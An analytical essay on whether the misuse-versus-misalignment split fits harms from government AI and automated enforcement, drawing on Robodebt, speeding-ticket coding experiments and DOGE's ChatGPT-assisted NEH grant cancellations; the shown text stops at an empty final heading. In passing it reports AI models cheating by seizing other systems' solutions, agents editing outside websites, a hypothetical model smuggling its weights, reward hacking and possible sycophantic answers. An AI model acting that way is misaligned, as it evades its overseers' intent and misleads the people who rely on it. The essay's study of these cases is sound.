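# Misuse, Misalignment and State Power: Testing a Common Way of Sorting AI Risk

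## The two categories and how to test them on a government

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them into two kinds by where the danger starts. Misuse is harm caused by a person deliberately using an AI system for a harmful end, as when a fraudster clones a voice to trick a family out of money. Misalignment starts in the system. In the narrow sense, an AI system is misaligned when it takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend. In the broad sense, misalignment is any gap between the goal a system pursues and what people wanted from it, even if the gap arose because somebody specified the goal badly.

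Governments now enforce rules using automated systems and AI models that help officials decide who owes money to the state, whose tax return to audit, where police patrol and who stays in immigration detention. When such a system unjustly harms people, observers tend to call the problem either misuse or misalignment. The choice matters because the remedies differ. Developers address misuse by vetting users, restricting access and watching for abuse, and they address misalignment by changing how they train the system and checking what it does. A harm that fits neither label may get the wrong remedy or none.

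Companies already use the labels to organise their work. OpenAI's *Research and releases* page lists a framework for investigating and disclosing model misalignment, with six initial reports, and a safety overview of the model GPT-6 Astra that names alignment and misuse safeguards as separate items. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company promised rules of this kind in September 2026, just after acknowledging that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A police department's harmful use of a well-behaved model would presumably not appear in such reports, because the model would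 not have misbehaved.

### From accidents to misalignment

The pairing is older than today's language models, though the misalignment category used to be called accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that people used AI unethically, most clearly when they had malicious motives, as with videos faked for political disruption. Accidents were harms from AI systems that behaved in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

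Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the two categories useful but too narrow. They argued that both focus attention, and therefore policy, on the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The technical explanation missed most of what led to the crash, and nothing in these events suggests that anyone at Uber wanted a death.

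Much of what had been called accidents later came to be called misalignment. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still describe the sorting into misuse and accidents as common, with misalignment counted among the accidents. But calling a car misaligned after a crash requires saying something about the goal its software was pursuing, which isn't necessary to call the crash an accident.

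Researchers at Google DeepMind separated the two ideas in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out four areas of risk in a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks:

- Misuse occurs when a user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer.
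- Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer.
- Mistakes are harms that follow directly from a short run of outputs, where the system did not know that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. An agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
- Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm.

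Shah and colleagues grouped risks this way because each group calls for different countermeasures. Their own plans address only harms large enough to hurt humanity as a whole, so they don't cover a wrongful fine. But they write that the groups apply to harms from AI in general.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts risks into three groups instead: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. Misalignment has no heading of its own but seems to belong mostly under malfunctions, which include unreliable systems and scenarios in which AI comes to operate outside anyone's control. The 2026 edition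 concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability, so it leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered and which matter a good deal when the user is a police force.

Shah and colleagues write that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. Bengio and colleagues say much the same about their three groups. One awkward case therefore proves little against either scheme. The division into misuse and misalignment would be seriously weakened if one recurring kind of harm kept falling outside both categories, or if sorting a harm into one of them kept leading people to remedies that fail. Government enforcement is a good place to look for such harms.

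### Whose intention counts

In public debate, people usually associate misalignment with systems far more powerful than the software in a benefits office. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analysed how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast reasoned about AI risk. Among those pessimistic about existential risk, a leading argument, used by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. A scoring program in a tax office has no such goals. Whether it can still be misaligned depends on the definition, and above all on whose intention is used as the standard.

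In the narrow sense, a system is misaligned when it knowingly goes against its developer's wishes. It is awkward to say that software knows something, and Shah and colleagues interpret knowledge broadly. A system's behaviour is misaligned, they write, if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and which must therefore be present in the system or its training. It is enough that researchers could detect the factor in the model's internal activity, even if the system cannot put it into words. Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the harm is a mistake.

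This makes the narrow sense of misalignment broader than it sounds. One of their examples is a decision-support system that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups, and a welfare agency could easily have a similar system. Another is a system that is rewarded in training for how many of its code changes are deployed, so it learns to get changes deployed rather than to write good code. In cases like the second, the fault comes from a reward the developer chose. The sense is still narrow because the harm has to go against something the developer wanted or would endorse. If the developer wanted exactly the output that did the damage, the system is not misaligned, however strongly the public objects.

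Other writers use the broad sense. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a system misaligned if it works just as its programmers wrote it but still conflicts with "what we actually wanted". Whether a system counts as misaligned then depends largely on who "we" are. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is similarly broad and includes failures to match "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". In a glossary entry, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

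| Source | What counts as misuse | Yardstick for misalignment | Where a government that harms people with AI would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Intentional harm by a user, against the developer's intent | The developer's intent | Misuse, if the developer objects; surveillance and entrenched dictatorship appear among the structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Use with the intention of causing harm | Developers, users, communities or society | Malicious use, if officials mean to cause harm |
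| OpenAI | Use that violates laws and democratic values | Relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent | Misuse; censorship and surveillance are among the examples |
| Grey and Segerie | Intentional deployment to cause harm | Human intentions and values | Misuse; nation states are among the possible culprits |

State surveillance is thus misuse for OpenAI and a structural risk for the Google DeepMind researchers. Read strictly, the four DeepMind areas also omit the case where an official intends a harm and the developer willingly supplies the system for it. Misuse and misalignment both go against the developer's intent, while structural risks, as Shah and colleagues describe them, are harms that no human or AI intends. The omission makes sense for a company planning safeguards for its own models. It makes much less sense when a ministry writes its own software, or when the vendor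 and the ministry want the same thing. The definition of misuse at the head of this section, a person deliberately using an AI system for a harmful end, covers these cases because it does not depend on what the developer wants.

Whether an AI system counts as misaligned depends on which goal it is judged against, as an invented case shows. A city council gives its health inspectorate money and legal powers to reduce illness from restaurant food. The head of the inspectorate has to justify a budget, and so asks for software that raises the share of visits in which inspectors find a violation. A vendor trains a model on past visits, and the share rises from 20% to 50%. But most of the new findings are paperwork faults in small family kitchens, where they are easy to find. The large caterers whose failures put people in hospital get fewer visits than before.

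In the narrow sense this system is well aligned, because it produces the high rate of findings the vendor intended and gives the head of the inspectorate what the order specified. In the broad sense it is badly misaligned, because it fails the council's purpose and what residents would say they wanted. Whether misalignment explains the harm therefore depends on which sense is used. If every gap between a goal and what the public wants counts as misalignment, the term covers any bad policy that runs on a computer, and calling a system misaligned no longer helps anyone decide whether to repair the machine or the policy.

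### Why a government is a hard case

A government makes much of the law by which other people judge whether a use of AI is wrong. It also runs most of the institutions that restrain misuse. Shah and colleagues list these institutions as social norms, domestic and international law, police forces, and military and intelligence forces. They stop some attacks before they happen and deter others, for instance through the threat of prison. This is a sensible account of how a society restrains a hacker, but it helps less when the suspected misuser is the police force or the ministry that directs it. Courts, elections and an independent press can still restrain officials, but they work more slowly than police making an arrest, and their strength varies greatly between countries.

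Some people in the industry have treated states as a separate danger for similar reasons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. According to a summary by Quartz, Amodei sorted the risks into five groups and listed misuse by states, especially authoritarian ones, separately from autonomy and misuse by individuals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay a must-read more for its remedies than for its warnings.

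Governments can also compel people. Someone who dislikes a company's chatbot can stop using it, but nobody can decline a tax audit or walk out of a detention centre. A fine has to hurt to work, and a prison sentence is a severe harm that a judge imposes on purpose, so an official's intention to burden someone is weak evidence of misuse. A better test is whether the official acted within the mandate, meaning the public purpose and legal limits under which the agency received authority to use the system. A traffic authority's mandate covers fining people for speeding but not for criticising the authority. The test is imperfect because a legislature can write a cruel purpose into law, and an official who carries it out then stays within the mandate while doing something that many people would call misuse.

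Finally, a government's decisions pass down a chain of authority, from the public and its legislature to an agency, then to particular officials, a vendor, and the system. At each link, somebody can lose or change the original intention. In the restaurant case this happened early, when the head of the inspectorate turned "fewer people fall ill" into "more visits find a violation", and everyone further down the chain did the job faithfully.

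The word "user" is ambiguous in government, so "operator" here means the agency or official who configures a system and gives it instructions. The developer, who built the system, is often a private company. The people the system acts on are usually neither, and they may not know it exists. The distinction hardly matters for a private person using a chatbot, who typically both instructs it and lives with the result, but in enforcement the result falls on someone other than the operator.

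The chain also limits what technical inspection can reveal. Shah and colleagues argue that misalignment is a property of the model itself, so examining the model is enough to assess it for given inputs, whereas assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks requires examining the wider setting. An engineer who examined the restaurant model would find that it predicts violations competently, but would not find the council's purpose or the budget rule that led the head of the inspectorate to choose that target. Shah and colleagues also note that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on help from other people. In an agency, those people include the clerk who would have queried an absurd demand. Automating the clerk's job removes the clerk from the chain, along with whatever judgement the clerk supplied.

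### Three questions

A case of harm by a government system can be sorted with three questions:

1. Did someone in control intend the harm?
2. Did the system depart from what its operator intended?
3. Would replacing the operator, or correcting the system, have prevented it?

"Someone in control" means anyone with effective power over the system, including a minister far above the operator or an outsider who has gained access to it. Only harm beyond the mandate counts, for the reason just given about fines. Intending a harm is different from failing to look for it. An official who never checks the error rate has been careless, perhaps culpably, while one who learns that the system is wronging people and keeps it running is much closer to intending the harm. Some cases fall between carelessness and intention, and a plain yes or no would misdescribe them.

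The question about departure compares the system's behaviour with what its operator wanted, not with what the developer or the public wanted. An agency's instructions usually exist in writing, so an investigator can check the system's behaviour against them, whereas what the public wanted is much harder to establish. The drawback is that a gap higher up the chain, like the one in the restaurant case, doesn't count as a departure by the system. It is classed instead as a case where nobody intended the harm and the system did as its operator wished.

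The question about prevention can be answered only if its terms are defined. Replacing the operator means putting a competent official of good faith in the same post, with the same law, targets, budget and software. Correcting the system means making it do what the operator intended. The question builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's proposal to ask whether changing one agent's behaviour would have made much difference to the risk. If neither change would have helped, the cause may be structural, meaning that it lies in incentives among many actors that would persist even if any one of them changed.

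Voice-clone fraud is an easy case because it counts as misuse on every test. Bengio and colleagues report that scammers have used cloned voices and faked video to impersonate company executives or family members, and that in documented incidents executives authorised transfers of millions. In one study they cite, listeners mistook AI-generated voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The fraudster, who is the operator here, intended the harm, and the voice generator worked as the fraudster intended, producing a convincing voice. With an honest operator there would be no fraud, and nothing in the system needs correcting. A developer could train the generator to refuse such requests, which might well prevent the crime, but only by making the system less obedient to its operator.

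An agent that cheats on its task gives the opposite pattern. OpenAI has described a model that, when asked to solve a problem, tried to get hold of other systems' private solutions. Nobody in control of the model intended this, and a different operator who set the same problem in good faith could have met the same behaviour. Correcting the system would have prevented it. This is misalignment in the broad sense, and most likely in the narrow sense too, given how generously Shah and colleagues define what a system knows. The two patterns are easy to tell apart even though, as Richard Ngo argues in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, misuse and misalignment may look almost identical from the outside once people misuse AI by sending agents to act on their own.

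Both cases are easy because the chain is short, with one person, one machine and no mandate to interpret. The restaurant case is harder to classify. Nobody intended the harm, which rules out misuse, and the system did what its operator wanted, which rules out misalignment by the operator's standard. A better head of the inspectorate might have prevented the harm, if good faith and competence were enough to resist a budget rule that rewards findings. But if most capable people in that post would have chosen the same target, it is up to whoever wrote the budget rule to fix the problem.

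### Evidence from simple software

Some of the best-documented harms by government systems involve programs that apply a formula or a fixed list of conditions. Few people would now call these programs AI. A programmer wrote every step, and an investigator with access to the code can read it. Bengio and colleagues explain that general-purpose AI models instead learn to accomplish tasks from data, and that their inner workings remain poorly understood.

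Such programs are worth studying because of that transparency. When a formula produces a false demand for money, the cause cannot be a hidden goal, so it must be in the rule, the data, or the people who chose and ran it. The case isolates one mechanism that would be hard to identify in a trained model. If a program with no goals of its own can wrong thousands of people while its operators believe they are enforcing the law, then that kind of harm does not require a scheming machine.

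Little more can be inferred from this. A fixed formula cannot know anything in the ordinary sense, so it could hardly be misaligned in the narrow sense, and that is no evidence about models that might be. A formula's mistake also does not show that a language model in its place would repeat it. The model might detect that a demand made no sense and supply the exception that the drafters forgot. It might also fail in ways that no formula can, for instance by learning a goal that matched its training data and then pursuing it in situations where the goal no longer fits. Evidence about these possibilities has to come from experiments on the models.

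## Rules applied to the letter: speeding tickets and Australia's Robodebt

Before a program can enforce a law, someone has to rewrite the law as steps a computer can carry out. The usual advice is to try this only with clear laws. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australian commentators consider rules easy to code when they spell out exactly what to do, but think a person still needs to decide anything that calls for judgement. According to *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), much of the scholarship assumes that translating a clear law into code is straightforward.

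A speed limit is about as clear as law gets. The limit and the car's speed are both numbers, and speeding is generally a strict-liability offence, so drivers are liable whatever they knew or intended. Even so, a programmer automating enforcement has to decide how often to measure, how far over the limit a car must be before it counts, whether a minute of steady speeding is one offence or many, and which drivers are exempt. A police officer with a radar gun makes these decisions almost without thinking, taking one reading, allowing a few miles an hour of leeway, writing one ticket and not stopping ambulances.

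A hypothetical example shows how much these decisions matter. A car drives for about two minutes on a road with a 55 mph limit, and a sensor records its speed every ten seconds: 54, 56, 57, 55, 58, 61, 63, 57, 54, 56, 58, 54.

| What the programmer counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 55 | 8 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 55 | 3 |
| Each unbroken run above 55, with a sensor that takes only every other reading, starting with the first | 2 |
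| Each unbroken run of readings more than 5 mph over the limit | 1 |
| Each unbroken run of readings more than 10 mph over the limit | 0 |

The slower sensor produces fewer tickets because it misses the moment when the car drops back to 55, so two offences merge into one. All five programs enforce the same limit on the same drive, and a lawyer could defend any of them.

### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

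Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tried this with real data in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper that Hartzog and Conti presented at Stanford Law School in April 2013. The researchers recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius over an hour-long commute and built a matching set of speed limits by hand. They asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that counted violations and issued mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave other students a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy.

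*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that for the same commute, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some of that spread presumably came from the different instructions, so it probably overstates how far programmers with the same instructions would disagree. Some students, particularly those applying the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer probably would. Hills also caused some violations that no driver chose to commit, by pushing the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly at it.

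The researchers asked the students afterwards whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all of them said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself. The experiment later appeared as a chapter in a book, which Sousa e Silva's *Robot Law* (2016) reviews. The review describes the coding of New York State traffic law as satisfactory, but says the software might ignore relevant circumstances that nobody expected.

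The experiment used one drive and programmers with no legal training, and a real agency would probably write a better specification than most of them had. The researchers reached more or less the same conclusion. They warned against leaving the coding of law to outside contractors, because details that look minor can greatly change the outcome and should be decided by someone with the authority to make rules. A vendor's programmer who sets the tolerance to zero, for example, has made government policy, possibly without noticing.

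Putting a lawyer on the team may not be enough. Escher and colleagues gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to build a tool that tells people how the law applies to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The tools mostly gave wrong legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when the team included a law student, and the participants did not notice the errors. These were students working on a research task, so the error rate may not carry over to a government department. But the errors' tendency towards strictness is still interesting, because the students had no budget to protect and no reason to be hard on debtors.

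Better instruments don't remove the problem either. In baseball, the umpire judges whether each pitch passed through the strike zone, a box above home plate whose edges the rulebook defines by the batter's body. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven years Major League Baseball spent working out how to automate that judgement. Twelve high-speed cameras could track the ball, but the league still had to decide which zone to enforce, because umpires had never quite called the one in the rulebook. The league chose a zone that differs from the rulebook's and let human umpires keep making every call, with the machine deciding only when a team challenges one. In a league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred that arrangement and 8% wanted full automation.

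Legislators could settle more of these choices themselves. Under proposals known as Rules as Code, they would produce a version of a law that machines can process, though COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, finds no settled consensus on what the term covers. This would at least leave the decisions to people with a mandate to make them, but it would not catch every error. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) finds unintended mathematical consequences in numerical rules from European traffic regulations, some of which the drafters could have missed even if they had written the rules as code.

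### What officials used to supply

Legislators could leave gaps in a law partly because they expected officials to fill them. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that many laws rest on unstated assumptions of leniency and discretion, and that limited police time has kept enforcement focused on the offences that matter most. Software designers have to foresee every circumstance that might excuse a violation and decide in advance how to treat it, whereas an officer only has to recognise one when it comes up. If a driver edges through a red light to make way for a fire engine, an officer at the junction would be unlikely to write a ticket, but a camera that records only the car and the light would trigger one.

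Designers can build in some leniency by setting a numerical margin. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. But such a margin covers only the kind of excuse that somebody anticipated and could measure.

An officer with the discretion to let one driver off can also use it to pick on another. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can make decisions more consistent and reduce bias and abuse. There is also good evidence that speed cameras make roads safer. At fixed camera sites in 750 New York school zones, speeding had fallen by 73% on average by December 2021, according to *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026). But because automation is efficient, people also encounter law enforcement more often in daily life. In 2013, Washington, D.C. issued over 580,000 speeding tickets by camera and roughly 80,000 through police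 officers, according to *Speeding into the Future* in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law.

Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that an agency that automates one of these should deliberately keep human judgement, and some inefficiency, in the others. A city could use cameras to detect speeding but have a person decide which cases deserve a fine. This works only if that person has the time and independence to reject cases the cameras flag, which a busy agency may not provide.

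The drivers in these cases did exceed the limit, so the complaint so far is that punishing them was too strict. The Practical Ethics post distinguishes this from a worse failure, in which the algorithm gets the facts wrong. Relying on averages can lead to either. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, points out that the police could use licence-plate readers to issue speeding tickets by timing a car between two points. This method would correctly identify speeding, because a car whose average speed is above the limit must have exceeded it at some point. Robodebt also relied on an average, but the average could not support the conclusion.

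### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It covered payments from the 2010–11 financial year onward. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and traced the scheme to a proposal by the Department of Human Services. The Minister for Social Services put the proposal forward as a budget measure in 2015.

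Australians on these benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office held annual figures. The department's program divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as an estimate of their fortnightly earnings. When the estimate did not match what the person had reported, the program automatically raised a debt, according to *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* from ACS, Australia's professional association for computing.

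Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits. While on benefits she earns nothing, and she correctly reports this. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. When that average is compared with her reports, she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits.

Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A person who earned A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to A$50. The calculation shows an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights, although the woman owes nothing.

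Averaging would have given the right total if she had been on benefit all year and her pay had varied only between A$200 and A$900, because within that range each extra dollar reduces the benefit by the same 50 cents. The method fails when someone was on benefit for only part of the year, or when their pay crosses the point at which the benefit starts to shrink or runs out. In the second case, the error can go in either direction.

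The scheme was likely to flag people who were on benefit for part of a year and in work for the rest. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* analyses data that the government gave the Commission. Recipients of Newstart (the unemployment benefit of the time) and Youth Allowance made up 75% of those affected, and only 20% to 40% of recipients of those two benefits had any earnings while receiving them. The majority had none, so any wages in their annual total must have come from a time when they were not on benefit. Averaging moved those wages into fortnights when they had earned nothing.

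Normally whoever claims a debt has to show that it exists, but the scheme shifted much of that burden to recipients. The department asked them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure, and used the average when they did not respond or could not document their pay. Because reviews reached back to 2010–11, recipients could need payslips from a job that had ended more than five years before. They had to appeal a decision the machine had already made, whereas Major League Baseball, with much less at stake, kept the human decision first and used the machine for appeals.

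Many of those who did appeal won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases. Each ruling settled only the debt of the person who had appealed, and the department kept using the formula for everyone else.

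### Who knew, and what followed

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that raising debts from averaged income was not consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following year nonetheless stated that no new legislation was needed. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

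The inquiry also heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality, according to The New Daily (2023). Holmes had expected to learn how a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the myriad other ways the scheme had failed the public interest. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and that the government persisted with it for nearly three more years. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful.

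Published figures for the number of people affected differ, probably because the sources count different things. ACS reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily, an average of about A$2,000 each. Some of them took out loans or drew down their pension savings to pay. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

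The two governments involved described the scheme very differently. The one that introduced it said it was recovering money that recipients had been overpaid. The next government, which had made the inquiry an election promise, describes more than 500,000 people as victims of an unlawful scheme in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That government had a political interest in this account, but the court ruling came before it took office, and the Commission itself found Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

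In 2020 the earlier government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, much of it refunds and cancelled debts rather than compensation. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the Commission made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making. It also reports that the Commission referred key figures for possible civil and criminal action in a chapter that remains sealed. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct. A year later the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

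### Robodebt and the three questions

The evidence suggests that the people in control of Robodebt at first wanted savings and took too little care over whether the debts were real, which is different from intending to take money from people who owed nothing. The case for intent grew stronger over time. Anyone who had read the legal advice, or who followed the tribunal's decisions and the public criticism after 2016, had good reason to think that the scheme was wronging people, and keeping it running after that was close to intent. A single label for the whole four and a half years would hide this change, as well as the difference between a junior official who never saw the advice and a senior one who did.

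Robodebt worked as the department intended, dividing annual income by 26 and raising debts from the difference. It followed its instructions literally, but those instructions were the department's formula rather than the law. The law tied each payment to income in a particular fortnight, so a program that applied the law to the letter would not have produced these debts. The speeding programs, by contrast, followed a valid rule more strictly than anyone had expected.

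Correcting the system would not have prevented Robodebt, because it already did what the department wanted. Replacing the operator probably would have helped. With the same law and software, a competent official acting in good faith could have relied on the legal advice and refused to raise debts from averages alone. The pressure for savings would have remained, and several layers of officials and ministers gave in to it, so one honest replacement low in the department might only have been overruled. But the law supported anyone who objected, which it often doesn't when a harm is purely structural.

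Robodebt was therefore misalignment only in the broad sense, because the system fell far short of what Parliament had enacted. But that description does not identify anything an engineer could fix. Misuse describes the later years fairly well but the beginning poorly, since the purpose throughout was to save money, and the false debts were a consequence that people first failed to check and then failed to stop.

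Many readers will object that Robodebt has little to do with AI, because the computer was only a tool and the important factors were ministers, lawyers and budgets. A clerk could have done the division by 26 by hand, and officials disregarded existing legal advice. Later assessments cited by Escher and colleagues trace the system's haphazard design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and reduce spending, and its developers could have adopted standards that lawyers and officials put to them but chose an efficient design that saved money.

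That seems right about the cause, but it does not explain the size of the scheme. Suppose an officer needs five hours to get someone's payroll records from employers and work out what they were entitled to each fortnight. Checking 526,000 cases would then take roughly 1,500 working years, and many of those checks would find no debt. A computer can raise a debt from average income almost instantly. Automation made it quick to accuse people before anyone had checked, and it left the accused to do the slow work of finding out what they had earned in a given fortnight. It also removed from the process the staff who might have noticed that a student with a summer job was being billed for months without work.

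The reply has limits, because an agency could have done much the same with form letters and a calculator once it had decided to accept averaged income as proof of a debt. That decision mattered more than the software. If the department had been required to hold records of what people earned in each fortnight before demanding money, it could not have raised these false debts, whether a clerk or a program did the arithmetic. A more capable system might have questioned the instruction to average, but only testing can show whether language models do so when an official prompts them.

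## Language models answering officials' yes-or-no questions

Literal instruction-following means carrying out the words of a command without the exceptions and purposes that the people who gave it took for granted. This should be less of a problem with a language model than with a formula like Robodebt's, because a model can often infer what people mean even when their words don't fully express it. But when an official's purpose is itself the problem, a model that infers it correctly serves the official at the expense of everyone else.

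The clearest evidence so far comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds research, archives, museums and public programmes. Congress told it to support, among other things, work on the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. Two young staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body Trump had just created, came to the NEH in March. Within a month they had cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, based partly on answers from ChatGPT. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how they did it.

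### One question, about 1,160 times

NEH staff had already rated every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection with DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology". Justin Fox, one of the DOGE pair, separately checked the grant descriptions against a list of "Detection Codes" that included "Tribal", "Immigrants", "Equality", "Melting Pot" and "Gay". He sorted the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants".

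Fox then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the agency's staff had rated not applicable. Each query began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a factual reply of under 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. The only project information in the query was the short description from the NEH's spreadsheet. One of Fox's files has about 1,160 rows of these queries. Neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications or the projects' websites. Fox admitted that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it understood the term.

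McMahon quotes many of the answers, including these:

| Project | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes, because sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes, because it celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | Yes, followed by a summary of the project and "#DEI" |
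| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction | Yes, because the event greatly affected Black civil rights |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes, because it recognises those veterans' contributions |
| Discussions of war literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No, because it focuses on veterans |

The plastics answer gives no reason for its yes. It is also nearly 180 characters long, so the model did not follow its instructions exactly.

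McMahon chose several of these examples because they are absurd, and they don't give an error rate. Fox's method also made false alarms likely, because people had already reviewed these grants and found no DEI in them. A second search would turn up mostly borderline cases and mistakes.

Judge McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have said yes so readily because it inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to satisfy the user. This is plausible but untested, and it requires the model to have seen the earlier requests, which it would not have done if Fox had started a new conversation for each grant. The wording of the question offers a simpler explanation. It asked whether a grant related "at all" to DEI, and almost any humanities project can be linked to diversity or inclusion indirectly. If the model had been answering only to satisfy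 the user, it could have found a way to say yes to the West Texas veterans grant too. Running the same descriptions with "Is this mainly about DEI?" would help settle the matter. If most of the yeses disappeared, the wording was probably the cause.

### What DOGE did with the answers

Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into the spreadsheets of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received these lists without learning that ChatGPT had helped write them. On 1 April he told Fox by email that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated reason showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, then drafted the termination notices and sent them under McDonald's name.

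Their lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and of Einstein. McMahon found that DOGE terminated 1,057 grants solely because it had marked them as DEI. Roughly 400 others lost their funding without that label, so a no from ChatGPT did not give a grant much protection. Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants" on the day he first met the agency's leaders, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate".

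### The ruling and the government's defence

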